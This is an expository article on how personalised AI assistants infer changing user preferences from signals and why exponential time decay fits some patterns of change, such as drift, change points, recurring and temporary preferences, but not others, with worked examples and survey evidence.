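# Changing human preferences and the limits of time decay in personalised AI

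## What preference signals are and how they go out of date

A personalised AI system adapts its answers, recommendations or actions to a particular user. Examples include chatbots with long-term memory, recommender systems, and software agents that book or buy things for a person. These systems cannot directly observe what a user wants, so they infer it from preference signals, which are the user's statements, choices, ratings and corrections. A signal can go out of date because what the user wants may change after she gives it. The most common remedy is time decay, which gives a signal less weight as it ages.

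### Preferences, signals and norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice is at most evidence of a preference. Behaviourists in economics treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice. Others think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, in which case the wording and setting of the question shape the answer.

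In practice, designers of assistants mostly treat preferences as mental states. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) models the user as a hidden preference state that changes over time and that an assistant observes only through statements, choices, corrections and requests. A signal can then accurately record what happened and still be a poor guide to the user's taste. The paper's example is buying a gift for a friend, which reveals little about what the buyer likes.

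Most signals are also weak evidence of what a person wants. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants using more than a million social-media events, of which only about 5% were explicit acts such as likes, saves and comments. The rest were implicit, and skipped posts alone made up nearly 64% of the total. Because a person may skip a post out of dislike or because they are busy, the researchers drew no conclusion from a single skip. They gave a preference one point for each explicit event that supported it and half a point for each implicit one, and added it to a user's profile as a long-term preference only when it reached 20 points from explicit events or 50 from implicit ones. This rule is sensible for scrolling data but would be dangerous for a remark that a person makes only once because they should not have to repeat it.

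Ruth, an invented user of a chat assistant, mentioned a peanut allergy 400 days ago and has not brought it up since. She asks for short replies nearly every week. Last month she became vegetarian. She wants gift ideas every December, but not during the rest of the year. She also once ate a bland diet for three weeks while ill, asking for plain rice and soup and turning down anything with spice. An assistant that kept all her messages would have a true record of all this, but it could not tell from the record alone which of these facts should shape tonight's dinner suggestion.

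Ruth's wish for short replies is a user norm, a standing rule the user expects the assistant to follow. "Make this one shorter" would be a one-off instruction, which no longer applies once the assistant has complied. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) used the term "standing instructions" for persistent constraints and preferences, such as a liking for Persian food that should guide a restaurant search when the user types only that she is hungry. A large part of the problem was deciding which of a user's standing instructions apply to a given request. An allergy, for example, is relevant to a recipe but not to a tax question. A stored preference's scope is the set of situations in which it applies.

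A single sentence can contain both a one-off task and a standing instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to email Sarah that the user will be late, and to show the user the draft before sending anything from now on. The email is today's task, but the request to see drafts also applies to later emails. Under the paper's definition, that request stays in effect until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, so the passage of time alone does not cancel it. People do drop rules without saying so, which makes an instruction's age weak evidence that it no longer applies. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and apply an instruction beyond its scope. Lu and colleagues describe an order of oat milk for one delivery only, which should not be repeated in every later order.

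Some standing rules never produce a signal because users don't volunteer them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules, for example avoiding crowded or loud events. An assistant that never asked about this rule will accept an invitation to a crowded event. If people commonly leave their rules unspoken, Ruth's 400 days without mentioning peanuts are not evidence that the allergy has gone.

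### The Bradley–Terry model and its fixed scores

Preferences are stationary when the process that generates the signals stays the same over time, and non-stationary when it changes, so that old and new signals come from different underlying preferences. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010), a survey of machine learning on changing data, defines a source as a probability distribution that generates observations. The concept is stable if every observation comes from the same source, and there is "concept drift" if the sources at any two times differ. Random variation from an unchanged source does not count as drift.

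The usual model for learning from comparisons is stationary. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score *s* and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose that, before last month, a lentil curry had a score of 0.5 for Ruth and a beef stew had a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, so the chance that she picks the curry is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would give the same chance, and equal scores would give 50%. Under this model, Ruth can choose inconsistently without changing her mind, picking the curry about 27 times in 100.

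In practice, an algorithm works backwards from a log of choices to find the scores that make those choices most probable. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the standard methods for training language models on human judgements use this model and so assume that the scores never change. When the scores do change, these methods treat the change as noise and give old judgements as much weight as new ones.

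Ruth's conversion shows how large the error can be. Suppose the curry's score is now 4 above the stew's, which gives her a 98% chance of choosing it. Her log holds 110 choices from before the change and 10 from after it. On average, she would have chosen the curry in about 30 of the old choices and nearly all of the new ones, or about 39 of the 120. A static model fitted to the whole log will put the chance at 33%, which is 65 percentage points too low for the present and slightly too high for the past. The fitted scores also give no sign of a change, because they look like those of someone who mildly prefers stew.

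### Five patterns behind conflicting signals

A user's new signals may disagree with her old ones for several different reasons. *EvoArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in changing environments, attributes changes in preference to new experiences, changed constraints, updated routines, context, and the limited period for which some preferences are valid. The pattern of a change over time matters as much as its cause, because the pattern determines which old signals remain useful.

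Drift here means gradual change in a preference, whereas "concept drift" also covers abrupt change. Žliobaitė's example is Kate, a news reader who is thinking of buying a flat and reads more property news as her interest grows. For a while she has both the old and new tastes, and the new one prevails more and more often. Drift can also happen in many intermediate steps, each too small to notice, as when someone takes a little less sugar in her coffee every few months. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also distinguishes these two forms of drift and adds that stepwise change has no clear boundary between old and new.

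A change point is a moment when a preference changes abruptly. For example, when Ruth became vegetarian, her meat recipes from the week before became misleading, while a remark about spices from two years ago may still hold. These changes are usually partial. *PEARL* (2026) observes that a user who moves from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones has not changed her mind about factual accuracy. Similarly, Ruth's change of diet does not affect how long she wants her replies to be.

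A recurring preference lapses and later returns. Ruth's interest in gift ideas is easy to predict because it returns every December, and Žliobaitė doesn't count seasonal patterns as concept drift when their timing is certain. Many other preferences return at less predictable times. Kate looks up the biographies of Formula 1 drivers some days after a race, and which drivers she looks up depends on who won. When a preference recurs, older signals can be more useful than newer ones. On 1 December, an assistant can learn more about gifts from Ruth's messages from a year ago than from her messages from November.

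In a temporary exception, circumstances override a preference for a time without changing it. Ruth's three weeks of rice and soup are an example, and once she recovered, the signals from before her illness became accurate again. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish enduring preferences from short-term intents, such as those that come with a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation and may expire when the situation ends. In the third week, though, a temporary exception looks like a change point, because both consist of a run of consistent recent signals that contradict older ones. The reason for the change would distinguish them, but Ruth may not have given it.

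The last pattern, noise, is variation in a person's responses while the underlying preference stays the same. Ruth, who likes short replies, sometimes picks the longer of two drafts because it happens to open with the fact she needs. Žliobaitė warns that the first signs of gradual drift are easy to mistake for noise.

People also make the reverse mistake of dismissing inconsistent choices as noise when there is a reason for them. In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose which steps an AI research tool should take in preparing a report, and later chose again. The second set of choices predicted the first with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 means perfect agreement, and scores for individual users ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. One user first asked for definitions of fall detection because they suited the report's intended audience. After switching from sharing the report to reading it, the user rejected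 the definitions because "they already know what a fall is". Without a record of that switch, the two choices look contradictory, though each was right for its purpose.

*VehicleMemBench* (2026), a test of assistants in cars, distinguishes between lasting changes in preference, corrections of errors, and preferences that hold only under some condition, such as driving at night. If an assistant wrote down "shellfish" when Ruth said "peanuts", her correction is not a change of preference, and the old entry was never true.

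### Three uses of time decay

In time decay, a number attached to a signal or a memory shrinks as it ages, usually at an exponential rate. Systems vary a good deal in how they use that number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies decay on the grounds that preferences go out of date, that recent information should prevail over older information that contradicts it, and that memory would otherwise grow without limit. These reasons address different problems, and a shortage of storage is not evidence that a user's preferences have changed.

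One use of time decay is to weight signals in an estimate. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for each time step of its age. In Ruth's log, her ten recent choices would count almost in full and her 110 older ones for less, so the estimate would move towards the curry. The old choices remain in the data, so a developer can later change the discount factor and fit the model again.

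Another use is to rank memories for retrieval. An assistant can seldom give the language model everything it has stored, so it selects a few memories for each request. The *Guide* describes a common scoring rule, a weighted sum of a memory's similarity to the request and its recency. Suppose similarity has a weight of 0.7 and recency 0.3, and Ruth asks for a dessert recipe. Her allergy has a similarity of 0.8 and, after 400 days, a recency close to 0, for a total of 0.56. Last week's remark that she enjoyed a lemon tart has a similarity of 0.6 and a recency of 0.9, for a total of 0.69. If enough remarks like that one outrank the allergy, the assistant will not give it to the model that writes the recipe, even though the entry is still stored and correct.

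This rule measures recency from the last time the system retrieved the memory, not from the day Ruth stated the preference. An outdated preference that the assistant keeps using therefore retains a high recency weight, even if she never confirms it. Ranking by age is also optional. *EvolveMem* (2026) has a setting for the half-life, the time it takes a memory's recency weight to halve, and leaving the setting empty removes age from the ranking.

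Systems can also use decay to decide what to delete. *FadeMem* (2026) prunes a memory when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has been dormant for more than a set number of days. This use leaves the least room for error, because a later signal cannot revive a deleted memory. If Ruth's gift list is deleted in June, the assistant has to rebuild it from nothing in December. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, many systems avoid outright deletion when storage cost is not a serious constraint.

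A system can keep these uses separate. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) describes a design in which facts whose weight has faded move from working memory to an archive that remains searchable. A separate switch, off by default, controls whether the weight also affects ranking. Core facts about who the user is do not decay at all, which the researchers call a policy decision rather than a measurement. Ruth's allergy would be safe under that policy, provided that the software had filed it as a core fact the one time she mentioned it.

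## How much human preferences change, and in what ways

Researchers measure how much preferences change by asking the same people the same question more than once. A person who answers differently the second time may have changed her mind, or she may just answer that question inconsistently. The time between answers helps to separate these possibilities, because answers given minutes apart differ mostly through inconsistency, while answers given years apart can also differ because people changed their minds. A third answer helps to show whether a change lasted.

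### Moral judgements over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, which took about 22 minutes, and completed up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people would not recognise the pairs. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

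For each repeated pair, the researchers found each person's most common answer and counted how often they departed from it. The average rate was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

People changed their answers more often when the choice was harder. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Those who took more features into account also changed their answers more often. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it depends on how people deliberate. But it could still be variation around an unchanged preference, since under the Bradley–Terry model a person with fixed preferences is also less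 consistent when two options have similar scores.

Researchers can measure this noise by repeating a pair within a session. Few people will revise their views on kidney allocation in 22 minutes, so when two answers from one session disagree, the cause is mostly noise. If answers disagreed 15% of the time within a session and 18% of the time between sessions a week apart, only the extra three percentage points would suggest change. The comparison is imperfect because people can tire or learn during a session. The 6–20% figure combines repeats within sessions with repeats across them, so it does not show how much of the instability was change.

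The session-by-session models are better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models fitted to 60 answers each would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences had not changed, but that disagreement should not grow with the time between sessions. It did grow, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time.

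Unstable participants were also harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 people who were unstable on both measures, repeated answers and session models, with 147 who were stable on both. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, depending on the type of model. Noise alone could explain that gap, because no model can predict random variation in answers. Noise is less able to explain why models trained on one session of an unstable person's answers tended to make more errors on later sessions as more questions went by. This increase was statistically clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

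The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which is too short to observe seasonal preferences or most effects of a new job or a new child, or to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. The participants were lay people judging invented patients. Many had probably never thought about kidney allocation before, so their views may have been less settled than their tastes in food.

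### Attitudes over four years

Longer studies can test whether changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people come to give different answers over the years. In both, *y* is a person's answer at time *t* and *v* stands for whatever has influenced her since the last time:

Active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

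Settled dispositions: y_t = U + v_t

Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so an influence's effect lasts until something else counteracts it. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline, *U*, and influences move her away from it only temporarily.

The two models have opposite implications for old signals. Suppose Ruth rates spicy food at 7, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10 in four successive years. If she is actively updating, the best guess for next year is 4, and the earlier ratings add nothing. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess is the average, 6, and the oldest rating is as informative as the newest. Halving the weight of a rating for each year of its age gives 5.4, which is not the best guess under either model. Discarding old ratings also makes the estimate less accurate when the baseline is fixed. If temporary influences typically move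 a rating by 2 points, the latest rating alone will typically miss the baseline by 2 points, and the average of all four by 1.

Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times at two-year intervals. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

Predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent of the two. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally useful, as the settled dispositions model predicts, and if φ is 1, only the more recent one matters.

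One item asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of those people (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people is less than 1% of the sample, yet this item had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others.

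Most items had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of active updating. Even at 0.6, an answer from four years ago should get two-thirds of the weight of an answer from two years ago. If weights kept falling at that rate, they would halve about every 3.4 years. Lasting change was more common on questions about gay rights, which were prominent in American politics at the time. On some items, lasting change was concentrated among people aged 30 or under.

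These estimates may understate lasting change. Recording errors and misunderstood questions look like temporary changes and pull φ towards 0.5. The constant α also absorbs any shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the same items using the pattern of all three answers. They treated each item in each group of respondents as a separate case, giving 536 in total. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. They stress that people with settled dispositions may still give answers that fluctuate a good deal around a fixed baseline.

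The evidence favoured active updating in every group for only three items: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home, and going to a bar. These are habits and possessions, which are closer than opinions about abortion to what a personal assistant deals with. Diets, hobbies and shopping habits may therefore change more durably than the overall result suggests.

Other researchers dispute how rare lasting change is. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argued that short studies miss it and used six long-running surveys instead. Lersch found strong evidence of lasting changes in people's attitudes and values over their lives, along with large fluctuations from year to year. But the lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

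That leaves less disagreement than the two models suggest. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to a focus on whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but generally small. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, measures how much modelling systematic change improves predictions of unseen answers, a task close to an assistant's own. On several questions from a British survey, the improvement was slight.

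### Risk preferences over twenty years

Research on risk preferences covers longer intervals. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or drinking, or chose between gambles in a task.

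The researchers examined how strongly people's scores at one time correlated with their scores up to 20 years later. Their model separates random error, a part of the preference that changes, and a part that stays the same:

r = R × [1 − C × (1 − s^t)]

Here *r* is the correlation after *t* years, and *R* is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. *C* is the share of the reliable differences that comes from changing factors, and *s* is how much those factors persist from year to year.

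For self-reported willingness to take risks, *R* averaged 0.61. If, for illustration, *C* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the correlation is 0.55 after one year, 0.34 after ten and 0.31 after twenty, and it never falls below 0.305. Without a stable part (*C* = 1), it would be less than 0.01 after twenty years. Bagaïni and colleagues found some change but also long-term stability, so very old answers still carried information. However, these correlations measure stability relative to other people, so they would not change if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

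Reliability depended heavily on the type of measure. It averaged 0.25 for the choice tasks, so about three-quarters of the differences between people on those tasks were random error. Among questions about how often people did risky things, reliability ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. A single smoking report is therefore much better evidence than a single choice between gambles, even if both are equally recent.

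Different types of measure also agreed poorly. The correlation between people's stated willingness to take risks and their behaviour in the tasks was only 0.15. An assistant that combines statements with choices could mistake a similar mismatch for a change in preferences. If Ruth calls herself an adventurous eater and then orders the same noodles for a month, the assistant may conclude that her tastes have changed, even though her words and orders might never have matched.

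Mistakes can also look like changes in preference. According to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, some tasks are designed so that errors look like a particular attitude to risk. Anything that lowers attention or motivation could then look like a change of preference. Similarly, a tired user who keeps accepting an assistant's first suggestion may appear to have changed preferences.

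### What makes preferences change

The surveys measure change but don't always identify its cause. Standard economic theory usually attributes it to new information, with a person's fundamental preferences staying fixed as she learns more about which options satisfy them. Suppose Ruth, now a vegetarian, stops ordering a restaurant's vegetable soup after learning that it is made with beef stock. Her preference about the soup has changed, though she wants to avoid meat as much as before.

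In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) argue that information cannot explain every change in preferences. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning that they matter to her at the time. She also has a stable ranking of combinations of properties, the "weighing relation", and compares two options by applying it only to their salient properties.

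One of their examples is a choice between cakes. The person's underlying ranking puts a cake that is both sweet and healthy first, followed by one that is only healthy, one that is only sweet, and one that is neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one, though she need not have learned anything new about either cake and her underlying ranking is the same. Her earlier preference returns when health becomes salient again.

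A change in which properties are salient to a person can last a long time. Dietrich and List describe someone who used to care about whether food was rich but, after suffering from gallstones, cares about whether it is healthy. They also suggest that a person's social role, life circumstances and the wording of a choice can affect which properties are salient. If an assistant has a record of these conditions for each preference signal, it can look for old signals given in conditions similar to the user's current ones.

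Dietrich and List object to defending the standard theory by describing the options in more detail and treating every change as learning. They argue that the person would then have needed to assign some probability to every relevant outcome beforehand, so she could never become aware of a possibility she had not considered. The standard theory also has trouble with people who guard against their own future preferences. For example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. Dietrich and List's model is also limited. It keeps the weighing relation fixed, so it does not explain how someone could notice the same properties as before and come to rank them differently.

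The effects of life events depend on the preference. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) examined marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement, using four long-running surveys in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It compared changes in the political views of people who went through each event with changes among people who did not, and found no substantive effect across 40 measures. Other preferences may still change. New parents, for example, may want very different restaurants, holidays and bedtimes while keeping the same views on taxation.

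Other people can also cause change. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that new social behaviours last partly because relationships and institutions support them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who give her a reason to keep going. By contrast, Vaisey and Kiley found little sign that changes in people's social circles had lasting effects on most of the attitudes they studied.

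Habituation means responding less strongly to something after repeated exposure. Someone who eats chillies every day may come to find a dish mild that they once found fiery, and ask for more heat. This change depends more on how many chilli dishes they have eaten than on how many weeks have passed. Satiation is a temporary loss of desire after having enough of something. If Ruth has eaten lentil curry three nights running, her recent orders show that she likes it, but she may well want something else tonight. Her desire for curry will probably recover in a week or two, so in this case an old signal becomes more useful as time passes.

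People can change a preference by reflecting on it, without any outside event, and being asked a question can prompt that reflection. In the kidney study, people with steadier answers tended to concentrate on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have grown tired and simplified the task. Whether an assistant should follow such a change depends partly on which explanation is right, and the choices alone could not show that.

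Time is only a proxy for these causes, because over a longer period a person is more likely to learn something, fall ill, make new friends or reconsider. How good a proxy it is depends on what happens in that period. One example in Kiley and Vaisey's data is a question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch of the US government. For people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the first two interviews, and φ was 0.95, so the oldest answer should have had only about a twentieth of the weight of the next one. For people interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014, all during Obama's presidency, φ was 0.57, so the oldest answer should have had about three-quarters of the weight of the next. The answers were the same age in both groups, so no single rate of decay could have given the right weights to both.

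## How exponential decay works and when it is the right rule

Under exponential decay with a discount factor γ, a signal that is *a* time steps old has a weight of γ^a. At γ = 0.95, a signal keeps 95% of its original weight after one step, 60% after ten and 0.6% after a hundred. The system estimates the preference as the weighted average of the signals, which statisticians call exponential smoothing. Gardner's *Exponential smoothing* (2005), a review of the method, traces it to Robert Brown, who developed it in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy. The Navy later used it to forecast demand for spare parts.

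### Half-life and effective sample size

The half-life, *h*, is the age at which γ^h = ½. Taking logarithms gives:

h = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

The half-life is 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024), people usually express the discount factor as a half-life, which is easier to judge. Few people could say whether a discount factor of 0.99 a day is too low for a taste in food, but most would have a view on whether a remark about food should lose half its weight in ten weeks.

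Decay also limits how precise an estimate can become. Suppose a user's signals vary independently, with variance σ², around a preference that never changes. An ordinary average of *n* signals has a variance of σ²/n, which keeps shrinking as signals accumulate. In an exponential average with a long history, a signal of age *a* has a share (1 − γ)γ^a of the total weight, and the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared shares:

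σ² × (1 − γ)² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

Setting this equal to σ²/n gives the effective sample size, (1 + γ) / (1 − γ), which is 39 at γ = 0.95 and 199 at γ = 0.99. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026), in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, note that it depends almost entirely on the discount factor, not on how many signals the system has processed. With γ = 0.95, an assistant that has processed 10,000 of a user's choices estimates her taste no more precisely than a plain average of 39 choices would.

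Software guides sometimes use another measure. *Choosing and Tuning a Decay Rate*, a guide to the bayesianbandits software library, gives the "effective window" as 1/(1 − γ), or 20 observations at γ = 0.95. After about that many observations, a signal's weight falls below 37% of its original value. Developers could therefore describe the same setting as a memory of 14, 20 or 39 signals, depending on the measure they use.

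### Lag and precision

A lower discount factor lets an estimate follow a change sooner but makes it less precise. The delay is easiest to work out for a complete reversal, in which a long history points one way and every new signal points the other. After *n* new signals, the old ones hold γ^n of the total weight, so the new signals outweigh the old after one half-life, which is 14 signals at γ = 0.95 and 69 at γ = 0.99. They hold 90% of the weight after 45 and 230 signals, respectively.

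Ruth's log of curries and stews shows both sides of the trade-off. Her true chance of picking the curry is now 98%, but the estimate without decay was 33%. In the table, each choice is one time step. The fourth column shows the estimate's typical error from noise alone, for a user who had always picked each dish half the time.

| Discount factor | Half-life (choices) | Long-run effective sample size | Typical error for a steady preference | Estimate for Ruth after 10 new choices |
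|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 9 | 17 percentage points | 91% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 8 percentage points | 56% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 4 percentage points | 37% |

The setting that works best for Ruth this month would be the worst choice for a user whose preferences are steadier. It will also work badly for Ruth in a year, because the assistant will rely on her last few choices when it could be averaging a year of consistent vegetarian ones.

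Gradual drift causes a lag too. The average age of the evidence, weighted by its influence, is γ/(1 − γ) steps, or 19 steps at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If Ruth's liking for spice rises by 0.01 points with each meal, the estimate will trail it by 0.19 points at γ = 0.95 and by almost a full point at γ = 0.99.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window gives equal weight to the last *W* signals and none to the rest. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes it as a discount of 100% for everything beyond a certain age. Its effective sample size is *W*, so a window of 39 signals is as precise as exponential decay at γ = 0.95.

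After a reversal, new signals outweigh old ones after 14 observations with exponential decay and after 20 with the window. Exponential decay gives the new signals more weight than the window does for about 31 observations, and less after that. After 39, the window contains nothing from before the change, while the exponential average still gives the old signals 14% of the weight. The window method also has to store the signals in the window so that it can drop the oldest.

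Researchers have compared these methods on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result only of the option it chose. A film service, for example, learns how a user likes the films she watches but not the ones it never showed her. According to the 2015 survey, sliding windows did slightly better than discounting in early experiments, and both did far better than a standard algorithm that ignored change. The two algorithms came from research on abrupt changes, which suit a method that forgets old data completely. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, argue that gradually fading weights can work better in practice when change is gradual. They also report that the basic window, weighting and restart algorithms for one standard problem have the same theoretical guarantee. To achieve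 it, all three need to know in advance how much the environment will change in total, which a designer seldom knows about a user.

Tuning has limits even when there is at most one change. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, studied the standard sliding-window bandit algorithm. A long window delays its response to a change because old evidence still counts, while a short one discards evidence about poor options, so the algorithm has to keep retrying them. They proved that, whatever the window's length, the worst-case loss over *T* rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), while another known algorithm keeps it to about T^(1/2). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a hundred times as many rounds multiplies the first loss by at least about 22 and the second by about 10. The proof doesn't cover exponential discounting, although the known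 guarantees for discounting have the same 2/3 exponent.

### The random walk behind exponential decay

In the 1950s, the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income with an exponentially weighted average of their past income. According to an economics lecture by QuantEcon, he defended the formula only as plausible. In *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts*, Muth (1960) worked backwards from the formula to find a process for which it would be the best forecast, one where some influences on income last for a single period and others are permanent. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, showed that this result was already implicit in a 1938 doctoral thesis.

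In terms of preferences, let *x* be what the user wants and *y* the signal she gives:

x_(t+1) = x_t + drift, where the drift has variance qσ²

y_t = x_t + noise, where the noise has variance σ²

The preference is a random walk, moving a little in an unpredictable direction at each step. The number *q* is the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. The standard method for estimating *x* is the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty with every signal.

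Let *P* be the variance of the estimate's error just before a signal arrives, in units of σ². The filter moves its estimate a fraction *K*, called the gain, of the way towards the signal:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (signal − old estimate), where K = P / (P + 1)

If the old estimate is very uncertain, *P* is large and *K* is close to 1, so the filter mostly adopts the new signal. The signal reduces the error variance from *P* to P(1 − K), which equals *K*. The preference then drifts, adding *q*, so the next *P* is K + q. After enough signals, *P* stops changing. Since K = P/(P + 1) also means that P = K/(1 − K), the steady state satisfies K/(1 − K) = K + q, or:

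K² / (1 − K) = q

From then on, each new estimate is (1 − K) times the old one plus K times the signal. The latest signal has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. This is exponential decay with γ = 1 − K. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) gives the same steady state in an equivalent form, K² + qK − q = 0.

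If Ruth's spice ratings vary by about 2 points around her true taste, q = 0.01 means her taste typically moves by 0.2 points between ratings. The gain is then about 0.095, so γ is 0.905, the half-life is about 7 ratings and the effective sample size is 20. If q = 1, her taste moves by 2 points between ratings, as much as the noise. The gain is then about 0.62, and the last three ratings have 62%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

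The formula also gives the amount of movement that a chosen γ implies. A designer who chooses γ = 0.95 in effect assumes that the preference moves by about 5% of the typical noise between one signal and the next. For γ = 0.99, the figure is 1%. *Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) makes the general point that Brown's smoothing methods are optimal only for a limited class of processes, and that people who use them tacitly assume their data come from that class.

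### What the random walk assumes

The gain is constant only if *q* is constant, so a fixed discount factor assumes that the user's preference is equally likely to change at any time. For the answers about confidence in the US executive branch, the right weights depended on whether the presidency had changed hands between interviews. Later methods estimate the rate of change from the signals.

A fixed discount factor also assumes that every signal is equally noisy. In the example with q = 0.01, *P* settles at about 0.105. If one of Ruth's ratings is a careless tap with four times the usual noise variance, the Kalman filter gives it a gain of 0.105/(0.105 + 4), or 0.026, instead of the usual 0.095. Weighting by age alone would give the tap as much influence as a considered rating from the same day.

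Another assumption is that preferences do not jump. The same *q* of 0.01 could come from movements of 0.2 points at every rating, or from a jump of about 2 points once every hundred ratings with no movement in between. Exponential decay is the best linear rule in both cases, meaning the best rule whose weights do not depend on the signals' values. But if the changes are jumps, a rule that adjusts its weights after surprising signals can do better. After a jump, exponential decay closes only 9.5% of the remaining gap with each rating. Between jumps, its effective sample size is 20, while the other rule could average every rating since the last jump.

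A random walk also has no tendency to return to where it was. Muth showed that, for this process, the best forecast for the next period is also the best forecast for every later one. An assistant that follows the rule in November will therefore predict the same interest in gift ideas from Ruth in December as in the following June. Most of the survey attitudes in Kiley and Vaisey's data returned towards a baseline, which fits a random walk poorly. A baseline that never moves corresponds to *q* = 0, or no decay. If influences on a preference last for a while and then fade, recent signals should get extra weight, but the weight of old ones should level off above zero.

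The derivation also assumes a long history. With a new user, the Kalman filter's gain starts near 1 and falls with each signal. For *q* = 0.01, the first four gains are about 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. Donker van Heel and Shephard found that exponential averaging stays close to the Kalman filter if the system divides by the total weight so far, though convergence is slowest when *q* is tiny. A common shortcut is to use the first signal as the starting estimate and apply the long-run gain from then on. With this shortcut, if Ruth's first rating is a mistake, it still has 37% of the weight after ten more ratings, compared with 5% if the system divides by the total weight.

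### Silence, and counting in days or signals

The derivation assumes that signals arrive at regular intervals, but people go on holiday, or go months without mentioning food. Suppose Ruth rated the spiciness of one dish 8 yesterday and, ten days earlier, rated another 5. With γ = 0.95 a day, the weighted average is 6.9. If she gives no more ratings for 100 days, both weights fall to 0.6% of their present values, but their ratio stays the same, so the average is still 6.9. Movellan (2015), in *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing*, derives for any set of observations that the estimate does not change between signals.

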